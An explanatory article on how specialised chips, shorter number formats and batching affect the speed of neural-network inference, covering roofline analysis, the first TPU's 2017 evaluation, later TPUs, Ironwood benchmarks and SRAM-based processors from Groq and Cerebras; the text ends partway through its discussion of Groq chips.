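# Faster neural-network inference through hardware: specialised chips, one-bit weights and sparse updates

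## What decides how fast a neural network runs?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. The language model behind a chatbot is a network with billions of weights. It reads and writes text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training means finding good values for the weights, and inference means running the finished network to get an output.

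Every use of a model takes time and electricity and occupies chips. Engineers can reduce these demands by building chips for the network's particular arithmetic or by storing the weights in fewer bits. They can also change and send only a small part of the weights when they update the model, but this mainly speeds up training and the delivery of new weights to inference machines, and doesn't make a single run of the network faster. How much each method helps depends on what limits the network's speed, which for language models is often not the arithmetic.

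### One layer by hand

A network consists of layers, and most of the work in a layer is multiplying a matrix (a grid) of weights by a vector (a list) of inputs. For example, a layer might have two outputs and three inputs, 1, 2 and 4. If the weights for the first output are 2, −1 and 0.5, that output is 2×1 − 1×2 + 0.5×4 = 2. If the weights for the second are 1, 3 and −2, that output is 1×1 + 3×2 − 2×4 = −1. Many networks then apply a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and the results (here 2 and 0) become the inputs of the next layer.

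The layer has six weights, each used in one multiplication and one addition to a running sum. Chip designers call that pair a multiply-accumulate and count it as two operations, so the layer required twelve operations.

Real layers differ mainly in size. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers. Its largest layer matrices hold about 59 million weights each, by the dimensions listed in *FlashFormer* (Nrusimha, Brandon and colleagues, 2025). *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, a 2025 online textbook by engineers at Google DeepMind, calls a deep-learning model "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". Processing a token therefore takes roughly two operations per weight, or about 16 billion operations for a model with 8 billion weights.

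### Training, prefill and decode

In training, the machine runs the network on examples, measures the error, works out how each weight contributed to it and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It processes many tokens at once, and no user is waiting for any particular one. Training also needs far more memory than inference. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* estimates that training takes roughly 40 GB for the parameters, 100 GB for the optimiser's bookkeeping and 2.5 TB for intermediate results. Inference needs one copy of the weights, which takes 26 GB at 16 bits per weight, plus some working memory.

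Inference on a language model has two phases. In prefill, the machine processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. To avoid reprocessing the entire text at every step, it saves two short lists of numbers per token per layer, the "keys" and "values", which it uses to compute later tokens. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text.

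During prefill, the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token of the prompt. During decode for one user, it must fetch the weight again for each token. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, argue that this difference makes today's accelerators a poor fit for decode, because GPUs (graphics processors, which now do most AI work) and Google's TPUs were developed around training, which resembles prefill but not decode.

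### Two limits and one rule

An accelerator can perform only so many operations per second and move only so many bytes per second between memory and its arithmetic units. Nvidia's H100, often used for comparison, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes (3.35 TB) per second. Nvidia's specification sheet lists twice as many operations, but How To Scale Your Model points out that the doubled figure applies only when the weights contain zeros in a prescribed regular pattern. In practice, H100s usually reach 80 to 85% of the lower figure.

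Which limit matters depends on the work. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs for each byte it moves. The little layer above performed twelve operations on six weights; at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight that is twelve bytes, so its intensity was 1. (This leaves out the inputs and outputs, which in a real layer are tiny beside the weights.) The roofline rule then gives the best speed possible:

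attainable operations per second = the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (arithmetic intensity × bytes per second)

OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* uses this formula to diagnose slow programs. A graph of attainable speed against intensity rises in a straight line and then goes flat, like a roofline. For the H100, it flattens at 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. Tasks below that intensity are memory-bound, and tasks above it are compute-bound. At an intensity of 1, the chip can sustain 3.35 trillion operations a second, about a third of one percent of its peak.

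Other chips show a similar imbalance. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, puts the corner at 281 for Nvidia's newer B200 and 247 for AMD's MI300X. The imbalance has grown over time. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Moving data also uses a lot of energy. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory, against a few picojoules for an on-chip operation, though those figures come from an old manufacturing process.

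### What a weight costs in bytes

The number of bytes each weight takes up depends on its storage format. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, some for the order of magnitude and the rest for the digits. The 32-bit version was the default for a long time. Bfloat16, the most common 16-bit version in AI, has the same range as the 32-bit format but fewer digits, and 8-bit and 4-bit versions have fewer still. An integer format instead stores evenly spaced whole numbers, and multiplying them by a scale factor shared by many weights turns them back into ordinary values. A 4-bit integer can run from −8 to 7, so with a scale of 0.01 it covers −0.08 to 0.07 in sixteen steps. Eight bits allow 256 values, and sixteen bits allow 65,536.

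Developers have been moving towards shorter number formats, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI chips. Using fewer bits always reduces memory traffic, but it speeds up the arithmetic only when the chip has circuits for the short format and the layer's inputs also use a short format. A common arrangement stores weights in 4 bits and unpacks them to 16 just before multiplying. This saves bytes but not arithmetic, and the unpacking adds some.

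Memory bandwidth limits how fast decode can run. Suppose a single user runs an 8-billion-parameter model on a chip with 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth. The chip must read all the weights once for every token, so, ignoring the KV cache, the time per token is at least the size of the weights divided by the bandwidth.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Least time per token | Most tokens per second |
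|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | 4.8 ms | 209 |
| 8 | 8 GB | 2.4 ms | 419 |
| 4 | 4 GB | 1.2 ms | 838 |
| 1 | 1 GB | 0.3 ms | 3,350 |

The H100's arithmetic alone would allow about 62,000 tokens a second (989 trillion operations a second divided by 16 billion operations per token). Even with one-bit weights, memory would still limit the chip to about one-eighteenth of that speed.

A chip's advertised arithmetic speed is therefore a poor predictor of its speed for one user. SemiAnalysis's *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, nine times the H100's 16-bit figure, and at 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. But the ceiling for the 16-bit model above rises only 2.4 times, from 209 tokens a second on the H100 to 500 on the B200, in proportion to bandwidth.

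These are ceilings, and how close a real system gets depends a good deal on software. Nrusimha and colleagues wrote a program that runs all of Llama 3.1 8B as one uninterrupted GPU job. On an H100 with one user and a short prompt, it produced 182 tokens a second at 16 bits, which is 87% of the ceiling. At 4 bits it produced 311, only 37% of the higher 4-bit ceiling. Cutting the bytes fourfold therefore made it only 1.7 times as fast, and the team suspects that unpacking the 4-bit weights had become the bottleneck.

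Less specialised software does worse. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) ran the same model at 16 bits in PyTorch, the standard programming framework. It reached 30% of the memory ceiling on an H100 and 78% on the L4, a cheaper chip with less than a tenth of the bandwidth. Chen attributes the H100's lower percentage to the fixed time the host processor spends launching each small piece of GPU work, which matters more the faster the GPU finishes it. This can explain only part of the shortfall, because recording the launches once and replaying them together made the H100 only 1.26 times faster on a similar model, and reaching the ceiling would have taken a factor of more than three. Chen also tried three software packages for 4-bit weights on the L4, and their speed-ups over 16 bits were 1.05, 1.38 and 3.59.

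### Sharing each fetched weight

The standard remedy for memory-bound decode is batching, in which the machine serves several users in one step and uses each weight it fetches for all of them. With 16-bit weights, the intensity of a layer roughly equals the number of tokens in the batch. Each user adds one token per decode step, so an H100 becomes compute-bound at about 295 users. Prefilling a thousand-token prompt is compute-bound even for one user, because the machine processes the prompt's tokens as a batch. At the H100's peak speed, the 8-billion-parameter model could read such a prompt in about 16 milliseconds, while writing a thousand tokens for one user would take at least 4.8 seconds.

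Shorter weights lower the critical batch, the batch size at which a chip becomes compute-bound. How To Scale Your Model calculates that the critical batch on Google's TPU v5e is 240 tokens with 16-bit weights and 120 with 8-bit weights, if the arithmetic stays at 16 bits. By the same reasoning, an H100 would become compute-bound at around 74 users with 4-bit weights and around 18 with one-bit weights. Beyond that point, shrinking the weights further doesn't increase speed unless the arithmetic also gets faster. Few-bit weights therefore look best in a test with one user, and the gain may be much smaller in a busy data centre.

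The KV cache complicates this picture. Users share the weights, but each has a cache of their own, which the chip must read at every step, so batching does nothing for the intensity of that part of the work. Patel and Singh put the cache of Llama 3 8B at 537 MB for a text of about 4,000 tokens. Adding that to the weights gives the following ceilings for one H100 at 16 bits:

| Users at once | Least time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
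|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 ms | 203 | 203 |
| 8 | 6.1 ms | 165 | 1,320 |
| 32 | 9.9 ms | 101 | 3,230 |
| 100 | 20.8 ms | 48 | 4,810 |

At 32 users, the caches already account for more memory traffic than the weights. At about 119, they fill the chip's 80 GB of memory, so with texts of this length the H100 never reaches the 295 users at which its arithmetic would become the limit. Singh concludes more generally that decode is memory-bound in practically every realistic setting. That seems right for long texts and conventional designs, though it rests on calculations from specifications, not on timings. In a similar worked example in *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), with 64 users on Nvidia's H20, decode that uses 80% of the memory bandwidth uses only 12% of the arithmetic capacity.

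Changes to the model can relieve some of this. In the Llama 2 example from How To Scale Your Model, a cache one fifth the size would raise the theoretical output of eight TPUs at a batch size of 240 from 964 to 4,529 tokens a second. Later Llama models adopted smaller caches.

### Fast for one user, or fast for all

The last two columns of that table show a trade-off between latency, the delay one user experiences, and throughput, the machine's total output, which largely determines the cost per token. Going from 1 user to 100 multiplies throughput by 24 but cuts each user's speed to about a quarter. An operator serving live conversations will keep batches small enough for replies to feel quick. An operator summarising a million documents overnight can use larger batches because nobody is waiting for each reply.

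Latency has two parts. The wait for the first token depends mostly on prefill, and therefore on arithmetic, while the pace after that depends on decode, and therefore on memory. Ma and Patterson note that models that generate long hidden reasoning before answering also delay the first visible token, because decode must produce all of that reasoning first.

A claim that a chip or format is "ten times faster" means little without the batch size and the length of the text. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, compared eight accelerators and found that none was best overall. In their model of a 70-billion-parameter network processing very long texts, the Cerebras CS-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, offered the best trade-off between latency and energy at small batches. At larger batches, the H100, the MI300X, the TPU and a chip from SambaNova did better.

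Specialised chips can raise either limit. A TPU is essentially a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory, and its dense grid of multipliers raises the operations per second. Designs that hold the weights in memory on the chip itself are meant to raise the bytes per second. Few-bit weights ease the memory limit by reducing the amount of data the chip has to move. With suitable circuits they also ease the arithmetic limit, and with one-bit weights, multiplication reduces to adding and subtracting. Sparse updates can reduce the arithmetic of a training step, or the traffic on the links that carry new weights from the training machines to the inference machines. Those links are far slower than a chip's own memory. Sparse updates don't change either limit of the inference chip itself.

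## How does a tensor processing unit run networks faster than a general-purpose chip?

A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in most computers, must be able to run any program. It therefore uses much of its area and energy for tasks other than arithmetic, such as working out which instruction comes next and moving numbers in and out of temporary storage. A neural network needs little of this, because its work is mostly matrix multiplication and the order of the steps hardly changes from one run to the next. A chip that only runs neural networks can leave out most of this machinery and use the space for multipliers.

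*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), by Jouppi, Young and colleagues, describes why Google built the tensor processing unit (TPU). Google discussed building special chips as early as 2006, but concluded that its data centres' spare capacity could handle the few suitable jobs almost for free. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition would double the data centres' computing load. Their team designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of GPUs. The first TPU, which entered service in 2015, could only run trained networks, and Google bought ordinary GPUs for training.

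### Inside the first TPU

The first TPU sits on a card in an ordinary server and takes its instructions from the server's CPU. It copies a network's inputs from the server into a 24 MiB buffer of fast memory on the chip. For each layer, it reads the weights from the card's 8 GiB of slower memory, multiplies the inputs by them, and applies the layer's simple function. The results stay in the buffer as inputs for the next layer, and the chip copies the last layer's results back to the server.

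The multiplication happens in a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell holds one 8-bit weight and can perform one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. The weights stay in place while the inputs move through the grid from left to right and the partial sums move from top to bottom. Engineers call this a systolic array, after the rhythmic pumping of the heart, and the idea goes back to around 1980. Most layers have more than 256 inputs or outputs, so the software cuts their weight matrices into 256-by-256 tiles, and a 4 MiB memory below the grid adds up the sums from different tiles.

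### A systolic multiplication, cycle by cycle

Suppose a small grid of two by two cells holds the weights 5 and 6 in its top row and 7 and 8 in its bottom row. Two examples go through the grid, the first with inputs 1 and 2, the second with inputs 3 and 4. Each example's first input enters the top row from the left, and its second input enters the bottom row one cycle later.

In every cycle, each cell multiplies the input arriving from the left by its own weight and adds the sum arriving from above. It then passes the new sum down and the input to the right.

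| Cycle | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = 50 |

The finished sums leave from the bottom row, 19 and 22 for the first example and 43 and 50 for the second. The one-cycle delay makes each example's second input reach the bottom row at the same time as the sum from its first input. Half the cell-cycles in this table are idle because the stream is so short. With a long stream, cells are idle only at the start and the end, and the TPU sends the next tile's work in right behind the current tile's, so the full grid can finish 256 sums every cycle.

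This arrangement reduces memory accesses. Each input read from the buffer is used by 256 cells, and each sum adds up 256 products before it leaves the grid. In a conventional processor, control circuits and reads from memory and registers (the small stores next to the arithmetic units) use far more energy than the arithmetic does. The team's conference slides, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), estimate that the grid uses each fetched value more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold.

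The TPU has no caches, which in a CPU keep copies of data the program may soon need again, and no branch prediction, which guesses which way a program will go. These features raise a processor's average speed but make its timing less regular. Control circuits take up 2% of the TPU's area, the multiplier grid a quarter and the buffer almost a third.

### From 65,536 cells to 92 trillion operations a second

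The grid has 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells. Each performs one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, per cycle, and the clock ticks 700 million times a second:

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

The TPU's clock ran at less than a third of the speed of the Intel CPU that Google was using, so the TPU's high peak speed came from its number of multipliers. Nvidia's K80, the GPU in the same data centres, had 2,496 multipliers for 32-bit numbers and a peak of 2.8 trillion operations a second.

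The difficulty is supplying that many cells with weights. The card's memory delivers 34 GB a second, so a tile of 65,536 one-byte weights takes about 1.9 microseconds to arrive, or about 1,350 clock cycles. If the batch contains 200 examples, the grid uses the tile for 200 cycles and then waits more than 1,100 cycles for the next one. By the roofline rule, the first TPU needs about 2,700 operations per byte to reach its peak, nine times as many as an H100.

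### The 2017 evaluation

Jouppi and colleagues measured six networks that made up 95% of the inference work in Google's data centres in July 2016. Two were multilayer perceptrons, plain stacks of layers like the one worked by hand earlier, which accounted for 61% of TPU use. Two were LSTMs, an older kind of network for speech and text, which accounted for 29%. The other two were convolutional networks, which slide the same small set of weights across an image or a game board, and they accounted for 5%. The six included parts of Google's search ranking and translation systems and of the Go program AlphaGo. They had between 5 million and 100 million weights, so the largest was about one-eightieth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

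The team compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell server CPU and with one of the two chips on a K80 card. The table shows their measurements and a ceiling calculated from the roofline rule.

| Workload | Operations per byte of weights | Ceiling (trillion operations/s) | Measured (trillion operations/s) | Speed relative to Haswell | Speed relative to K80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron 0 | 400 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
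| Perceptron 1 | 336 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM 0 | 128 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM 1 | 192 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional 0 | 5,776 | 92 | 86.0 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Convolutional 1 | 3,500 | 92 | 14.1 | 71.0 | 26.3 |

Memory limited the speed of four of the six networks, the perceptrons and the LSTMs, which made up 90% of the TPU's use. On the busiest workload, the first perceptron, the grid was active in only 12.7% of cycles. The team explains that the TPU was still faster because its peak speed was so high that even a small fraction of it was relatively large.

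The paper's main claim is that the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as contemporary CPUs and GPUs, but the upper figure applies only to the CPU. Averaged over the six workloads, the TPU was 14.5 times as fast as the CPU if each workload counts equally (by geometric mean) and 29.2 times as fast if they are weighted by use. Against the GPU, the same averages were 13.2 and 15.3. On one of the LSTMs, the TPU was no faster than the GPU. Some of that network's matrices measure 600 by 600, and the TPU must pad them to 768 by 768 to fill whole tiles, so almost 40% of the cells do no useful work.

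Google based its decision to build the chip on the other headline figure, 30 to 80 times the operations per watt, which leaves out the power of the server that hosts the TPU. With the server included, the TPU delivered 17 to 34 times the performance per watt of the CPU and 14 to 16 times that of the GPU. Those ratios apply to busy machines. At a tenth of its full load, the TPU still drew 88% of its full power, because the short schedule had left no time for most energy-saving features.

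The TPU's advantage also depended a good deal on Google's need for quick answers. The developers of the first perceptron required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. This limited the K80 GPU to batches of 16 and 37% of the throughput it could reach without a deadline. The TPU's regular timing let it use batches of 200 and reach 80% of its best throughput. By the team's figures, removing the deadline would have cut the TPU's lead on this workload from 16.7 to 7.7 times over the GPU, and from 41 to 21 times over the CPU.

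### What faster memory would have added

The team also estimated how a modified TPU would have performed, using a model of the chip that matched the real hardware to within 8% on average. In the model, they replaced the memory that holds the weights with GDDR5, the faster memory used in the K80, which raised the bandwidth from 34 to about 180 GB a second. The average speed rose 2.6 times with all six workloads counted equally, or 3.9 times when weighted by use. These gains fell to 1.9 and 3.2 times after including the time the chip spends exchanging data with its server. The change would have needed about 10% more chip area and another 10 watts per chip, though the team thought a smaller buffer could recover most of the extra area.

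More arithmetic capacity would have helped much less. Raising the clock speed by half would have made little difference to average performance, and quadrupling the number of cells, to a grid of 512 by 512, would have slowed the chip slightly. For example, a 600-by-600 matrix takes 18 microseconds when covered by nine small tiles but 32 when covered by four large ones, because each large tile holds four times as many bytes and more of it is padding. The designers had expected large batches until Google's own developers told them that quick replies mattered more for most services.

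### Was the comparison fair?

Some of the TPU's measured advantage comes from its number format, which other chips can also adopt. The TPU computed with 8-bit integers, while the CPU and GPU used 32-bit floating-point numbers. Shorter numbers ease the memory limit and allow smaller multipliers that use less energy.

Jouppi and colleagues had 8-bit CPU results for only one of the six networks, because using the CPU's integer instructions well took a lot of work. 8-bit arithmetic gave that network a gain of about 3.5 times. They estimate that if the other five had gained as much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in performance per watt would have dropped from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. By the same arithmetic, its speed advantage would have dropped from about 15–29 times to 4–8 times. The K80 GPU had no 8-bit arithmetic, so they could not run an equivalent test on it.

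Newer GPUs did support 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's P40 could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's peak, but it drew 250 watts and was not available in early 2015. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 article by the same team, adds that a fair test against a newer GPU would include a newer TPU. It also says that the 8-bit networks were as accurate as the 32-bit versions. It gives five reasons for the TPU's lead, which are the 8-bit format, the two-dimensional grid, the systolic flow of data, the single processor with its regular timing, and the omission of features that neural networks don't use.

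This is a good defence of Google's purchase, since the company had to choose among the chips it could buy in 2015, but it is weaker evidence for the systolic design itself. The rest of the design probably contributed a factor closer to 4 to 8 over a CPU, although the 3.5 figure comes from a single network. The effect of 8-bit arithmetic is also hard to separate from that of the rest of the design, because the team could fit 65,536 multipliers on a fairly small chip only by making each one 8 bits wide.

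### Later generations

Google's later TPUs also compute in floating point, and the company uses them for training as well as inference. The clearest change is in the memory. The table combines figures for the first TPU with figures for later chips from the trade publication StorageReview. The v5p's 8-bit speed is unofficial. The last column is speed divided by bandwidth.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte needed to reach the peak |
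|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU (2015) | 92 trillion | 0.034 TB/s | 2,700 |
| TPU v5p | 918 trillion | 2.8 TB/s | 330 |
| TPU v6e | 1,836 trillion | 1.6 TB/s | 1,150 |
| TPU v7, "Ironwood" | 4,600 trillion | 7.4 TB/s | 620 |

From the first TPU to Ironwood, arithmetic speed rose 50-fold and memory bandwidth more than 200-fold. The 2017 paper recommended roughly this shift towards memory bandwidth, though Google didn't follow that recommendation in the v6e.

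After the first TPU, Google shrank its grids to 128 by 128, then returned to 256 by 256 with the v6e, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, a SemiAnalysis article by Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026). The larger grid has the same weakness as in 2015. The attention layers of Llama 3 8B, which relate each token to the earlier ones, work with blocks 128 numbers wide, so they can fill at most half of Ironwood's grid. Models with blocks of 64 can fill at most a quarter. Nvidia's GPUs now have matrix units too, but these work on small tiles and lose almost nothing on blocks of these sizes.

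Large models need many chips, so Google also built a network that connects TPUs to each other without going through their servers. In Ironwood, each chip connects to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. The grid's opposite faces are joined to form a torus, which halves the longest route along each axis. Up to 9,216 chips can work together this way.

In 2026 Google previewed an eighth generation in two versions, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* names Broadcom as the designer of the 8t and MediaTek as the designer of the 8i, and gives an unconfirmed target date of late 2027. Ibarra and colleagues call this the first time Google has separated the two tasks into distinct architectures. Google had already made TPUs specifically for inference, including the original and the later TPU v4i. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that the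 v4i could not run PaLM, then Google's best language model. Chips take years to design and models change faster, so a specialised chip always risks being unable to run newer models.

According to Google's specifications, the 8i has 384 MB of on-chip memory, three times as much as its predecessor. Its new network, Boardfly, shortens the longest route among about a thousand chips from roughly 16 steps to 7. Ibarra and colleagues write that the on-chip memory is meant to hold the KV cache of reasoning models. At 16 bits, the cache for one text of 4,000 tokens would not fit in a single chip's on-chip memory even for the small Llama 3 8B, so it would have to be stored in a shorter format or split across chips.

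The performance figures for both chips are still claims. In Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's $250B AI Chip Opportunity Takes Aim At NVDA*, the investment analyst Beth Kindig says the 8i improves performance per dollar over Ironwood by up to 80% and the 8t by up to 2.7 times. She also cites 121 billion billion operations a second for a group of 9,600 TPU 8t chips. Per chip, that is about 2.7 times Ironwood's peak, but it counts 4-bit operations, while Ironwood's figure counts 8-bit ones. If the 8t runs 8-bit arithmetic at half its 4-bit speed, as many chips do, the gain at equal precision is closer to 1.4 times.

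### Ironwood against Nvidia's chips in 2026

For most of the TPU's history, outsiders relied mostly on Google's own measurements. In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues published the first results for the Ironwood TPU on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open inference benchmark. They ran the open model Qwen3.5 397B with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Ironwood and Nvidia's B200 and B300 all used 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8).

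The results depend heavily on what each chip costs. SemiAnalysis estimates the cost for a very large buyer to own and run a chip, rather than the cloud rental price, and sells the detailed model behind its estimates. The hourly costs in the table were calculated from the ratios and the one hourly cost in the article.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied cost per chip-hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
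| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens/s per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at that setting | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens/s per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 s | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

"Tokens" here includes the prompt. The model wrote only about one in nine of them, so assigning the full cost to those would raise $0.181 to about $1.63.

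At the slowest setting, 20 tokens a second for each user, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Almost all of this advantage came from its lower cost, as it produced only 5% more tokens per chip. At 100 tokens a second, the figures imply that an Ironwood chip produced about 14% fewer tokens than a B200 and 18% fewer than a B300, but was still cheaper per token. Its advantage over the B200 at that speed would disappear if it cost about a quarter more per hour. The advantage is larger for Google, which pays an estimated $1.03 an hour.

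In the 2017 results, the first TPU was 13 to 15 times as fast as the GPU it was compared with, whereas Ironwood is about as fast as a B200 and cheaper. GPUs have since adopted matrix units and short number formats, the two features that helped the TPU most. Part of the remaining price difference presumably comes from Nvidia's profit margin rather than from how the chips work.

Nvidia's chips did better in several respects. They produced more tokens per chip across most of the range, and they delivered the first token sooner at the setting where Ironwood's cost advantage was greatest. The B200 was also cheaper per token at median response times of around 30 seconds. Nvidia kept its lead when its chips ran the model in 4 bits, at some loss of quality, since Ironwood has no 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 connected Nvidia GPUs, was about 30% better per dollar at medium response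 times, even with Ironwood at Google's internal cost. That comparison was uneven because the Nvidia rack ran prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, which lets each group specialise, and the public TPU software could not yet do this well.

The choice of model and software tuning also affect the results. Google picked Qwen3.5 as the first model for its new software, and engineers spent hundreds of hours on it. Ibarra and colleagues say that Google has good reason to start with models whose shapes suit the grid, so the result may not carry over to other models. Tuning alone can change results as much as some differences between the chips do. In one TPU test with 128 simultaneous requests, storing the KV cache in a different layout raised throughput by 16.5%.

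A second round in November covered more models and a harder task. The benchmark, which Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced in *AgentX*, replays real sessions of AI coding agents. The text grows with every turn, and the machine can reuse most of it from the cache. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* gives the same kind of cost basis for these tests, ownership cost at the volumes of a very large buyer. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) reported the Ironwood results in *The Iron(wood) Throne*:

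| Model | Ironwood's number format | Tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8-bit | 1.2 to 2.7 times B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X at 8 bits; behind Nvidia at 4 bits |
| Qwen3.5 | 8-bit | Ahead of GB300 at 8 bits at every speed; level with GB300 at 4 bits |
| Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights | 1.15 to 2.5 times GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X; "competitive" with GB300 |
| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit weights | "Competitive" |

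Ironwood had to unpack the 4-bit weights of the last two models before multiplying, so the 4-bit format reduced only memory traffic. On Qwen3.5, Google's software could now separate prefill from decode, and the GB300 no longer had the advantage it held in September. Nvidia then submitted a new 4-bit result for the GB300. Shan and colleagues put it at 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood at 8 bits over most of the range, though their summary calls this "parity". They expect that Nvidia could regain a slight lead at 4 bits with more tuning, but not at 8 bits on certain models.

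## What is gained by keeping all the weights on the chip?

Decoding for one user is slow because the chip has to read every weight from memory for each token. GPUs and TPUs keep the weights in HBM, stacks of memory beside the processor. Groq and Cerebras designed processors that keep the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. Google's TPU 8i still keeps the weights in HBM but has a larger on-chip memory for caches.

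SRAM sits next to the multipliers, and a processor can read thousands of small blocks of it at once. But SRAM usually needs six transistors per bit, while the DRAM in HBM needs one transistor and a capacitor, and manufacturers can stack it. A processor of ordinary size therefore has room for only a few hundred megabytes of SRAM.

Groq calls its chip a language processing unit. Jonathan Ross, a former Google engineer who had worked on the TPU, founded the company in 2016. In December 2025 Nvidia made a $20 billion deal for a non-exclusive licence to the technology and hired Ross and most of his engineers. Nvidia now sells the latest version as Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips.

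The Rubin and Groq 3 figures in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Groq 3 LPU and Groq LPX racks join Rubin platform* (2026), and the rest come from Golden and colleagues.

| Processor | Memory for the weights | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB (HBM) | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU (2026) | 288 GB (HBM) | 22 TB/s | 13 ms |
| First Groq chip | 0.23 GB (SRAM) | 80 TB/s | 0.003 ms |
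| Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB (SRAM) | 150 TB/s | 0.003 ms |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 44 GB (SRAM) | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 ms |

The last column gives the minimum time per token when the weights fill the memory. By this measure, the Groq 3 chip is almost 4,000 times faster than the Rubin GPU. Its bandwidth is only seven times higher, and the rest of the difference comes from the Rubin GPU having 576 times as much memory to read. Groq's approach therefore relies on many chips reading small shares of the model at the same time.

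### A processor that follows a timetable

While a program runs, an ordinary processor decides such things as which data to keep in a cache and which of two messages to send first. Groq moved these decisions into the compiler, which translates a model into instructions beforehand. As StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) explains, the chip has no caches, and data crosses it at exactly one hop per clock cycle. If a result leaves one unit at cycle 100 and the next unit is ten hops away, the compiler schedules that unit to start at cycle 110. Neither unit has to send a request or wait for a confirmation.

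The timetable also covers the links between chips. All the chips in a rack are synchronised to a common clock, so one chip can send a result on the cycle it is ready and another can use it on the cycle it arrives. According to Nvidia, results travel in pieces of 320 bytes, and a chip can send the first piece while it is still computing the rest.

These links matter because a model has to run across many Groq chips, and engineers can divide it in two ways. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few layers and passes its output to the next group. For a single user, only one group works at a time. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds part of every layer. The chips read their parts at the same time, but they have to combine their results before the next layer can start. With one user each message is tiny, so the fixed delay before a transfer begins can add more time than dividing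 the layer saves. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip conference in August, gives a delay of 350 nanoseconds between two Groq 3 chips.

### Sixty-two chips or one GPU

A model with 31 billion weights takes up 31 GB at 8 bits per weight. At 500 MB each, 62 Groq 3 chips are needed to hold it. A single Rubin GPU holds the whole model and has 257 GB to spare. Memory bandwidth alone sets these ceilings for one user:

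| Arrangement | Calculation | Least time per token | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU | 31 GB ÷ 22 TB/s | 1.4 ms | 710 |
| 62 Groq 3 chips, one after another | 31 GB ÷ 150 TB/s | 0.21 ms | 4,800 |
| 62 Groq 3 chips, all at once | 31 GB ÷ 9,300 TB/s | 0.0033 ms | 300,000 |

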